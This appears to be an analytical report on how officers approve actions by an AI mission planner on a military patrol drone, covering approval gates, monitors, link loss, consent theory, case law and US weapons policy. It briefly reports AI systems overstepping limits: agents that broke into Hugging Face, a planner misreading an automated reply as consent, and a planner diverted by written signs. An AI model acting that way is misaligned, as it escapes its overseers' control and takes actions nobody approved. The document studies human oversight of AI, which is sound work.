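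*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to sign the effects of an action instead of its text. Before an agent changes a program, software calculates what the change would do to the current version of the code, and the authorization covers that result. If the code changes before the edit is applied, the authorization is no longer valid, even if the text of the edit is the same. In 400 test episodes, the researchers observed no unauthorized effects, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. If the episodes were independent, zero failures in 400 is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, at 95% confidence.

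Software can calculate some effects of the descent, such as the battery charge it will use. It can also make the approval depend on current conditions. If a ferry drifts at 2 meters per second and the officers take 40 seconds to decide, the ferry has moved 80 meters since the picture they are looking at was taken. A field such as "only if the ferry is within 100 meters of the landing stage" lets the gate cancel the approval if the ferry is farther away.

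But no program can calculate how the passengers will react to a low-flying aircraft, or whether the enemy will now guess what the patrol is looking for. A proposal to fire a weapon leaves out even more about its consequences. "Fire at the truck at these coordinates" doesn't include the facts that the truck is carrying fuel and has stopped beside a clinic. The officers might see the clinic in the picture, but probably not the fuel.

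### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

A series of harmless actions can also produce a result that the officers have ruled out. Suppose the command forbids revealing to anyone outside headquarters where the friendly engineers are working, but the scope lets the aircraft send ferry reports to the river police. The planner photographs the south bank with the engineers in the background, puts the picture in a ferry report, and submits a request to send the report to the police. The scope allows the recipient and the type of report, so an officer who sees only this request will probably sign it.

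Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how often people notice such problems. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and had each one approve or reject 12 requests from an office agent, for 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction that the user had set, such as a rule to send an auditor only summary totals. Some of these requests were forbidden in themselves, and others only because of earlier steps.

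Each volunteer used one of four screens. The simplest showed a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. A third also showed the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps. The fourth, which the researchers had designed, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined result. For example, it stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

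| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and the evidence that rearranging it helps is weak. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the rate of wrong approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the new screen than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the forbidden result depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with each screen.

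The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They also warn that violations are much rarer in real work than in their test, so people may get used to clicking "approve". Trained officers might do better than the volunteers, but even volunteers with the best screen approved about one forbidden request in four. If two officers made mistakes independently at that rate, both would approve about 6% of forbidden requests, but two officers who look at the same screen will tend to miss the same things.

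Software did better at part of this task. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks which data each file came from. When it blocked suspicious actions, the number of runs with a forbidden effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for one small agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The monitor needs complete records. When the researchers removed some, the share of violations it detected among those that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%.

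For the patrol, ordinary software could mark every picture of the south bank, along with every file that contains part of one, and the gate could refuse to send marked files to the police. Limits on totals, such as a budget across several purchases or a maximum number of minutes over the landing stage, are even easier to enforce. Combinations of actions that nobody thought to forbid are harder to catch.

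### Fifty-four seconds per decision

Suppose an aircraft makes 400 decisions on a six-hour patrol. An officer who approves every decision has an average of 54 seconds for each. If the same officer is responsible for twelve such aircraft at once, the average falls to 4.5 seconds.

The volunteers who had the restriction and the full log took a median of 38.6 seconds per approval. At that speed, 400 approvals take 4.3 hours. One officer could keep up with one aircraft, but if the planner waits for each answer, the aircraft spends 4.3 of its six hours waiting. Twelve aircraft would need 51 hours of reading in a six-hour shift, which would take nine officers working without a break, or eighteen if every action needs two signatures.

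An officer with 4.5 seconds per decision doesn't have time for even the shortest screen, which took the volunteers 16.3 seconds and led them to approve more than half of the forbidden requests. The volunteers' times come from office tasks, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for officers who approve an aircraft's actions.

The unit can instead reserve fresh approval for a few actions. If only 6 of the 400 decisions need it, twelve aircraft produce 72 requests in six hours, or one every five minutes. That leaves time to study the picture and ask a question. An action is a good candidate for fresh approval if nobody can undo it, the scope has no field for the judgment it needs, and it can wait a minute or two.

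| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Fresh approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Fly to a point in the zone at 300 meters | Yes | No, the scope is enough |
| Report to headquarters | Hardly necessary | No |
| Return to base | Yes | No, and it has to work without a radio link |
| Descend to 120 meters over people | Not once they have seen the aircraft | Yes, if being seen matters |
| Send pictures to someone outside headquarters | No | Yes |
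| Follow the ferry out of the zone | No, if it crosses a border | Yes |
| Fire a weapon | No | Yes |

For weapons, the hard requirement is that the action can wait. A truck driving at 10 meters per second covers almost 400 meters while one officer reads the request. If the target is a parked truck or a bridge, a delay of a few minutes usually matters little. A system that shoots down incoming rockets has only seconds, so a person can't approve each shot, and control has to come entirely from limits signed beforehand.

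### When the link is down

Fresh approval needs a working link when the action is proposed. If an enemy jams the radio, the aircraft can do only what somebody has already signed. The unarmed patrol loses little, because it can still watch the river, store its reports and fly home. But it can't follow the ferry out of the zone, and the chance to learn where the trucks were going may be lost for good.

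The unit has to decide in advance what the aircraft does when a request for approval gets no answer. If silence counts as refusal, the jammer can block every action that needs approval. If silence counts as consent, the jammer can remove the officers from the decision, which is worse for actions that can't be undone. Ordinary software should apply this rule because a planner might take a garbled or delayed message as permission, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did with an automated reply.

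The officers could instead approve likely actions before the aircraft flies out of range, such as "Follow a ferry up to 2 kilometers beyond the zone between 14:00 and 16:00". That turns the fresh approval back into an open mandate, and AP2's way of bringing the user back doesn't work without a link. The officers would sign before there is a ferry to look at, so a log like Ganesan's should leave the ha flag unset even though their signature is valid. They also couldn't withdraw the permission if the engineers moved to that stretch of river at 14:30. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and a short expiry would suit this permission too.

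## What the approver has consented to

The permission "Follow a ferry up to 2 kilometers beyond the zone" lets the aircraft follow a ferry that nobody has seen yet. If the planner misidentifies a hospital boat as a ferry and follows it, the signature on the permission is still valid, but it's much less clear that the officers agreed to this flight.

A person can be blamed for something they never agreed to. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. What the officers agreed to also matters when nothing has gone wrong, because a maintenance crew needs to know whether it may still launch, the vendor needs to know whether it may install an update, and a neighboring unit needs to know whether it may reuse the file.

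### Four cases from the river

Suppose the officers read the test report and then signed the original four-sentence mission file. The file doesn't define "vehicle" or "cross" and doesn't name the planner's version. A gate keeps the aircraft inside zone 4. Then one of these things happens:

1. A maintenance crew installs the vendor's new planner overnight. On its first patrol, the new planner leaves trucks on ferries out of its reports.
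2. A truck drives into the ford and turns back. The planner takes "cross" to mean reaching the other bank, so it doesn't report the truck. The officers wanted to hear about it.
3. The test report gave a 1.5% chance of missing a truck on a patrol. With everything exactly as tested, the planner misses one.
4. An enemy transmits false satellite navigation signals. The aircraft's software places it over zone 4 while it photographs a village across the border, and every check by the gate passes.

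### Four answers

The narrowest answer is that the officers approved only the text. It is the only thing both of them certainly saw and the only thing a stranger can check years later, and nobody can add to it after an accident. An officer who signed "Stay inside the zone" can point to those words if anyone claims that the officers agreed to a flight outside it.

But the officers signed to have an aircraft do something, and the text leaves much of what it should do unspecified. At the ford, the planner's reading of "cross" fits the text as well as the officers' reading does. The text also stays the same when the crew replaces the planner, so the approval would carry over to any planner, tested or not.

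At the other extreme is the view that the officers approved whatever the system does with the text. They knew that a planner interprets its instructions, sometimes badly, and they launched it anyway. This view is simple to apply, and it stops them from claiming the good patrols as their decision while disowning the bad ones, much as an investor who lets a broker choose the trades can't keep the gains and return the losses.

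This answer makes the approval useless to the people who rely on it. If the officers have approved everything, the crew has no reason to check which planner is on board. It also confuses being accountable for a result with having agreed to it. A narrower answer, "whatever this planner version does", handles the replaced planner better, but it still counts the photographs of the village as approved.

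A third answer is that the officers approved the range of behavior in the evidence they saw. Someone who has read the results of 3,000 simulated patrols knows what the planner usually does with a ferry and how often it misses a truck. Regulators approve medicines in roughly this way, using trials that show the side effects and how common they are. At a rate of 1.5%, the officers should expect the planner to miss a truck in about three of 200 patrols. If it misses one in thirty of them, its behavior is outside the range they approved.

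Every real patrol differs somewhat from every simulated one. If the enemy builds a pontoon bridge, which no test included, somebody has to decide whether the tests are still adequate evidence of how the planner will behave. The test results may also include behavior that nobody wants. In the test report, the harbor master's board diverted the planner in 6 of 100 flights. Officers who sign after reading this haven't agreed that the aircraft should obey boards.

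So accepting the risk of a failure is different from approving the failure. A patient who accepts a 1% risk of infection has not agreed to be infected, and the consent form would not justify a surgeon infecting one patient in a hundred on purpose. Similarly, a vendor that built the planner to skip a truck on one patrol in 67 would be acting outside the approval even though it matched the reported rate.

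Finally, the officers may have approved a purpose and left the means to the planner. They want to know what the enemy is moving over the river, and the file is a way to find out. A planner is useful largely because it can deal with a pontoon bridge that nobody listed. If the officers had wanted only what the file literally covers, a simpler program might have been enough.

The four-sentence file doesn't state the purpose. One officer may want to count supplies, and the other to learn whether the enemy is testing the ford. A purpose also doesn't limit the methods used to achieve it. Reading number plates from 30 meters, following the ferry and flying across the border would all help show what is moving. The agents that broke into Hugging Face kept trying to solve their assigned test long after their methods had become unacceptable.

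| Case | The text alone | Whatever the system does | Behavior in the evidence | A purpose, with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New planner after signing | Approved, since the text is the same | Approved | Not approved, since the tests were of another planner | Unclear, unless the officers gave the discretion to one planner only |
| Truck at the ford left out | Unclear | Approved | Within the approval if the tests showed this reading | Depends on which purpose the officers had |
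| Known failure to report a truck | Not approved | Approved | Risk accepted | Not approved, though the officers may have accepted the risk |
| Flight over the village | Not approved | Approved | Not approved, since no test included false signals | Unclear, since the planner was still pursuing the purpose |

Reading the signature as consent to whatever the system does gives a definite answer in every case, but the answer is wrong for the new planner and the village. The evidence is the best guide in these cases, as long as it separates the risks the approver accepted from the behavior the approver wanted. A purpose is still needed to settle the pontoon bridge case, and a text to mark the border.

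### Consent under a description

Medical ethics has dealt with a similar problem for decades, since a patient who signs a form can't know everything the surgeon will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that a person consents to someone's action under a certain description. The officers might consent to "a flight over the landing stage at 120 meters", but the same flight is also "a flight that shows everyone on the ferry that the army is watching". An officer who agreed to the flight under the first description might have refused it under the second.

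In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) explains that consent, like belief, is an attitude toward a proposition (roughly, a statement). You can believe that an aircraft is over map square 5 without believing that it is over a clinic, even if the clinic is in square 5. O'Neill argues that consent likewise covers specific statements about limited aspects of a situation and doesn't transfer even to closely related statements.

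Consent to an action isn't automatically consent to its consequences. O'Neill (2003), in *Some limits of informed consent*, calls consent intransitive in this sense. If officers agree to a low flight and it causes a panic on a ferry, they haven't agreed to the panic.

There is a strong argument that the officers did not approve everything the system does. Agreeing that the planner will interpret a text is different from agreeing that it will fly over a foreign village. Agreeing that the tested planner will fly the patrol is also different from agreeing that its successor will, however similar the two planners are.

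Taken strictly, though, O'Neill's point would mean that almost nothing is approved, because no description is detailed enough to distinguish a battery reading of 41% from one of 42%. In *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) accept that consent can't be fully specific or explicit, and argue that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. In their account, people use consent to set aside particular obligations, prohibitions and rights in controlled ways.

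Before the officers sign, three rules apply to the patrol: aircraft stay out of zone 4, nobody flies an untested planner, and nobody crosses the border. Their signature lifts only the rule about zone 4. For each surprise, the unit can ask whether a rule forbade the action and, if so, whether the officers lifted it. The new planner and the flight over the village both broke rules that were still in force. The planner's failure to report the truck at the ford broke no rule, so it was a failure to do the job, not an unapproved action.

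The comparison with medicine is limited because a patient gives up a right of their own, while the officers decide about other people, and nobody on the ferry agreed to anything. Theories of consent can therefore help establish what the officers approved, but not whether the flight was right. O'Neill thinks consent provides only limited justification even in medicine. She values it mainly because it assures people that nobody has deceived or coerced them. By that standard, an approval given after reading a falsified test report is worth little, even if the officers understood every word.

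### What fixes the boundaries

If consent is always somewhat incomplete, something has to settle the cases that the description leaves open. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) considers three kinds of answer. He defines scope as the range of actions that a person permits by giving consent. The ford example shows how the three answers differ.

The scope of consent might depend on what the approver had in mind. This respects the officers' control over their own decision. But if one officer was thinking only of road vehicles and the other included boats, their signatures on the same file would have different scopes, and the crew that launches the aircraft couldn't find out what either had in mind.

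What the consent covers might instead depend on what the giver successfully communicates. That works if the officers brief the crew and the crew understands them. If the crew misunderstands "cross", the officers have communicated nothing on this point, and it is hard to say what anybody may do.

Dougherty prefers a third answer. He holds that consent is behavior that expresses the giver's will about how somebody else behaves, and that certain evidence about the appropriate way to interpret that behavior determines the consent's scope. People justify what they do by pointing to someone's consent, so he argues that its scope has to depend on something that can serve as a justification between the two people. Private thoughts can't easily serve as one because the other person can't observe them.

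In the river example, the evidence would include the mission file, the order behind it, the test report and what the officers told the crew. If the order asks for "any attempt to use the ford", the file probably covers the truck that turned back, even though the word "cross" is ambiguous. If the file names no planner version but everyone knows the officers read a report about one version, the crew can't reasonably take the signature as permission to fly another.

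The crew, the vendor and other units rely on the approval. The planner does not, because no one expects it to justify itself to the officers. The officers should therefore write for the people who will decide whether to launch, as well as for the model that will read the mission. This means they can change the scope of their approval by adding evidence, such as a line in a separate document, which can settle what two signatures on the mission file left open.

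### Whose state of mind counts, and when

The Singapore Court of Appeal decided a similar question about trading programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through a program. After an error in Quoine's systems, B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, a contract can fail if one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But both sides had left the trading to algorithms, and no person was thinking about the price when the contracts were formed, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine.

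A majority of the judges looked to the programmer's state of mind. The law firm summary RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that algorithms work within parameters the programmer sets and generally do only what they were programmed to do. The trial judge had considered the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* reports that the Court of Appeal also considered his state of mind after that, up to the formation of the contract. The court found that B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake, and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

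The longer period makes sense for the patrol as well. Suppose the officers sign on Monday, believing that the south bank is empty, and hear on Tuesday that friendly engineers have moved there. If the aircraft flies on Wednesday, it would be strange to ask only what they knew on Monday, because they had a day to withdraw the approval. An officer who signs a mission in advance should keep thinking about it until the aircraft has landed.

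The case is also the best legal support for the idea that people approve whatever their system does. According to Asia Law Network, the court treated the error as a mistaken assumption about how the platform worked, which doesn't undo a contract, and considered it Quoine's job to set limits that would block trades at unprecedented rates. Someone might likewise tell the officers that they should have set a better gate. But B2C2 was a trading partner that wanted to keep what it got from a bargain, and the maintenance crew has no comparable interest in a flight by an untested planner.

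The court was also applying contract law to deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on what the ruling leaves open, defines a deterministic algorithm as one that gives the same output for the same input. A planner with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic fits that definition. But the court looked at the programmer's state of mind because the programmer had chosen the parameters and could be expected to know what they did. Fixing a seed doesn't give the officers that knowledge. Their state of mind is good evidence of what they wanted but much weaker evidence of what the planner would do.

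### What US policy requires of weapons

The US military's main rule on this subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the best guide.

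The directive doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't cover the river patrol. It would define an armed successor as an autonomous weapon system if the aircraft could select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Testing, training and doctrine for such a weapon must provide "sufficient confidence" that it will complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other constraints that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

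The standard is what people intended, and testing provides evidence that the weapon will act within that intent. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend as targets. If a planner attacked an ambulance because the file listed "vehicles", the attack would be unintended, even though it fits the text. The definition of failure includes spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations, so false navigation signals would not excuse an attack on the wrong side of the border.

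Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security compared the 2023 text with the version it replaced (Scharre, 2023). The older directive required these measures to "ensure" the result, and he calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is also the only realistic one, since no number of successful test flights can ensure that the next one succeeds. Scharre also notes that the limit on the geographic area is new, as the previous version mentioned only a timeframe.

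The directive limits what an approval covers. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures later change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Commanders must also use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

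This works only if the reviewers recorded what they approved. The directive requires a new review when the changes "substantially differ", but gives no number or test for deciding when they do. A new planner every month might count as a substantial change to the algorithms, or as routine maintenance. The White House also bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that troops depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. That would help with a vendor's silent update, but someone in Washington could still approve an update without the two officers on the river hearing about it.

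The directive also requires monitoring, so that the department notices when changes to the system or its environment call for more tests. Monitoring may be weaker in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of ten officials building AI projects for the Pentagon. Three didn't know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An approver who relies on such monitoring should find out who does it.

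The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, either. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the belief in a "human in the loop" requirement a myth. Yet a Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. An officer who had heard only the official's statement might sign a mission for an armed aircraft, assuming that a person would have to approve every shot. If the signed limits don't require that, the officer has misunderstood what the signature permits.

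### Orders to people

A commander might object that a written order has never fixed what a lieutenant does, yet commanders have signed orders for centuries without saying that they had approved nothing. The lieutenant may read "cross" differently than the commander meant it, believe a false report, make a bad decision when tired, or fall ill and leave a deputy to carry out the order.

Military doctrine even encourages some of this freedom. Mission command, which the US Army and many other armies use, goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander briefly states the purpose and desired result, called the commander's intent, and lets subordinates decide much of how to achieve it. If the situation changes and the detailed order no longer fits, subordinates should use their initiative to serve the intent.

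This is the strongest form of the purpose answer, and it shows why a loosely worded order can be a good one. But under the doctrine, an order is not enough by itself. The US Army's principles of mission command include intent and initiative, but also competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which commanders have to build before they can safely leave decisions to others. Someone approving a planner should therefore ask which of these are present.

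The lieutenant and the commander have attended similar schools and practiced crossings together, so both know what "report vehicles" usually means in their unit. The planner has learned from a huge amount of text, probably including field manuals, but nobody in the unit has watched it learn. Tests can replace part of this experience. A commander can watch a planner fly 3,000 simulated patrols, more than any lieutenant will ever fly, but the lieutenant is less likely to do something bizarre on the next one.

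**The ability to ask back.** Before a mission, subordinates often explain to their commander how they plan to carry out the order, which exposes misunderstandings. The unit can do this with a planner by asking which of the four events at the river it would report. But the planner may not act as it answered when the same event reaches it as a camera report in the middle of a flight. During the patrol, it may not recognize that an order is unclear, it may have no radio link, or it may misread the reply. The lieutenant can also lose the radio link or misread a reply, but would seldom mistake an automated message for the commander's consent.

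A lieutenant is the same person on Thursday as on Monday, and the unit knows if somebody else takes over. A vendor can replace a planning model overnight and keep its name. With a hash check, though, the model is the more stable of the two, because the unit can prove that the weights are identical to last year's, while a lieutenant changes with experience and lack of sleep.

The lieutenant expects to answer for the patrol to people who can end a career, and can refuse a clearly unlawful order. That expectation affects what the lieutenant does in the air, which is part of why a commander can leave so much unspecified. A planner can produce an explanation on request, but nothing happens to the planner if the explanation is false. Developers can train a model to stay within its instructions, but the unit has to measure how well that training has worked.

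Machines given the same instructions are also more likely than people to share a mistake. Forty lieutenants who read an unclear order will misread it in different ways, and some will call to ask what it means, while forty aircraft with the same planner and the same file may well all make the same mistake on the same afternoon.

Neither a lieutenant nor a planner can learn from the order what the commander didn't know. False signals can mislead both, and neither makes the word "vehicle" precise. In both cases, the commander approves a job and some discretion, not each action that follows. The objection is right that approvals don't need to fix every action. But it doesn't show that a signature can replace the years of service a commander and lieutenant have shared, so the officers have to write down more for the planner.

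A planner's initiative also needs firmer limits than a lieutenant's. If a lieutenant learns that the enemy has moved to zone 5, going there may be what the commander wants. The officers usually shouldn't let a planner make the same decision by itself, because a painted board might have caused it. They can give the planner a purpose and discretion within limits that a gate enforces, and require a new signature for anything beyond them.

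### An approval statement for mission 58

The officers can record all this in a statement and sign it together with the mission file. In the example below, the mission file now defines "vehicle" and "cross", and the unit has tested that version. The hashes and results are invented.

| Entry | What the officers sign | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved mission | One flight by aircraft 0417, mission 58, to tell headquarters which vehicles enter the river in zone 4 | Gate, for the aircraft and mission number |
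| Files and versions | Mission file 72b0…e914; planner bundle 4be1…a07c; serving software d93f…52e8; vendor's instructions and tool descriptions 05fa…c3d8 | Loading program, before takeoff |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, reasoning on, seed 41, memory empty at takeoff | Loading program |
| Tests read | Report a61d…7f20: 3,000 simulated patrols, 20 hard cases with 100 flights each, and ten days of attempts to break the planner | Nothing; the officers confirm that they read it |
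| Risks accepted | Missing a truck in up to 1.9% of patrols; diversion by a written board inside the zone | Nothing; headquarters compares real results with these rates |
| Limits | Zone 4 and the corridor to base; 120 to 400 meters; reports and pictures to headquarters only; at 20% battery or below, only return and report | Gate |
| Fresh approval | Two officers for any flight below 200 meters; no answer means no | Gate |
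| Discretion | Where to look, in which order, how to word reports, and what else to report as unusual | Nothing, within the limits |
| Expiry | 18:00 UTC on Monday, 7 December 2026; after that, only an emergency return and landing | Gate and the aircraft's clock |
| Changes that end the approval | Any different file or setting; snow, thick fog, or radio or navigation jamming; friendly troops entering the zone; three missed trucks in 20 patrols with this planner; withdrawal by either officer | Loading program for files and settings; the duty officer for the rest |
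| Not approved | Weapons; flight outside the limits for any reason, including false position data; following boats out of the zone; obeying signs or unsigned radio messages; treating "no vehicles crossed" as proof that none did | Gate for some of these; people for the others |

The last column keeps readers from mistaking a wish for a control. Nothing on board stops a sign from influencing the planner. The entry is there so that the crew and headquarters know such influence is a fault, even when the flight stays inside the zone. The date is included because "18:00 on Monday" would be true again a week later.

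This statement settles the four cases. The loading program rejects the new planner, and if a technician bypasses the program, the flight has no approval. The truck at the ford entered the water, so the definitions required a report, and the missing report counts as a miss. The officers accepted the risk of the known failure, provided it does not happen too often. The photographs of the village are unapproved even though the gate allowed the flight, and the crew should bring the aircraft home as soon as anyone notices the false signals.

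The planner still has to decide what is unusual, and the duty officer has to decide when fog is thick. Officers who find this unacceptable can set a visibility threshold in meters or reserve the decision for themselves.

Parts of the Pentagon already use similar elements. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, issued in October 2026, allows interim, conditional or time-bound approvals if tests show a low or manageable risk. It also tells the armed services to review a weapon's safety only once, as long as its configuration and use stay the same and no significant change brings a new risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The department issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so anyone who borrows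 the memorandum's wording should use that version.

The announcement's wording, "same system, configuration and use case", is a good short test, and the patrol statement adds what counts as a change. The memorandum requires a documented reason for every denial, but the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, which makes approving easier than denying. A statement like the one above at least requires a written basis for approval.

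The Pentagon's new rules on software development are a partial model for recording versions. Teams that use AI to generate or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule wouldn't necessarily cover a planner in flight, but a unit could keep the same kind of record for one.

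A unit with forty missions a day can't write forty of these statements from scratch. Most entries won't change unless the planner does, so software can fill them in and highlight what differs from the last statement the officers signed. The officers should read the highlighted entries and the test results themselves, because approving a form without reading it gives the crew false evidence of what the officers agreed to.

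The mission file and the statement can't each contain the other's hash, because changing either file would change the hash the other needs. The statement therefore contains the mission file's hash, and the loading program checks the statement first. Each officer should also sign the statement separately, so both names stay on record.
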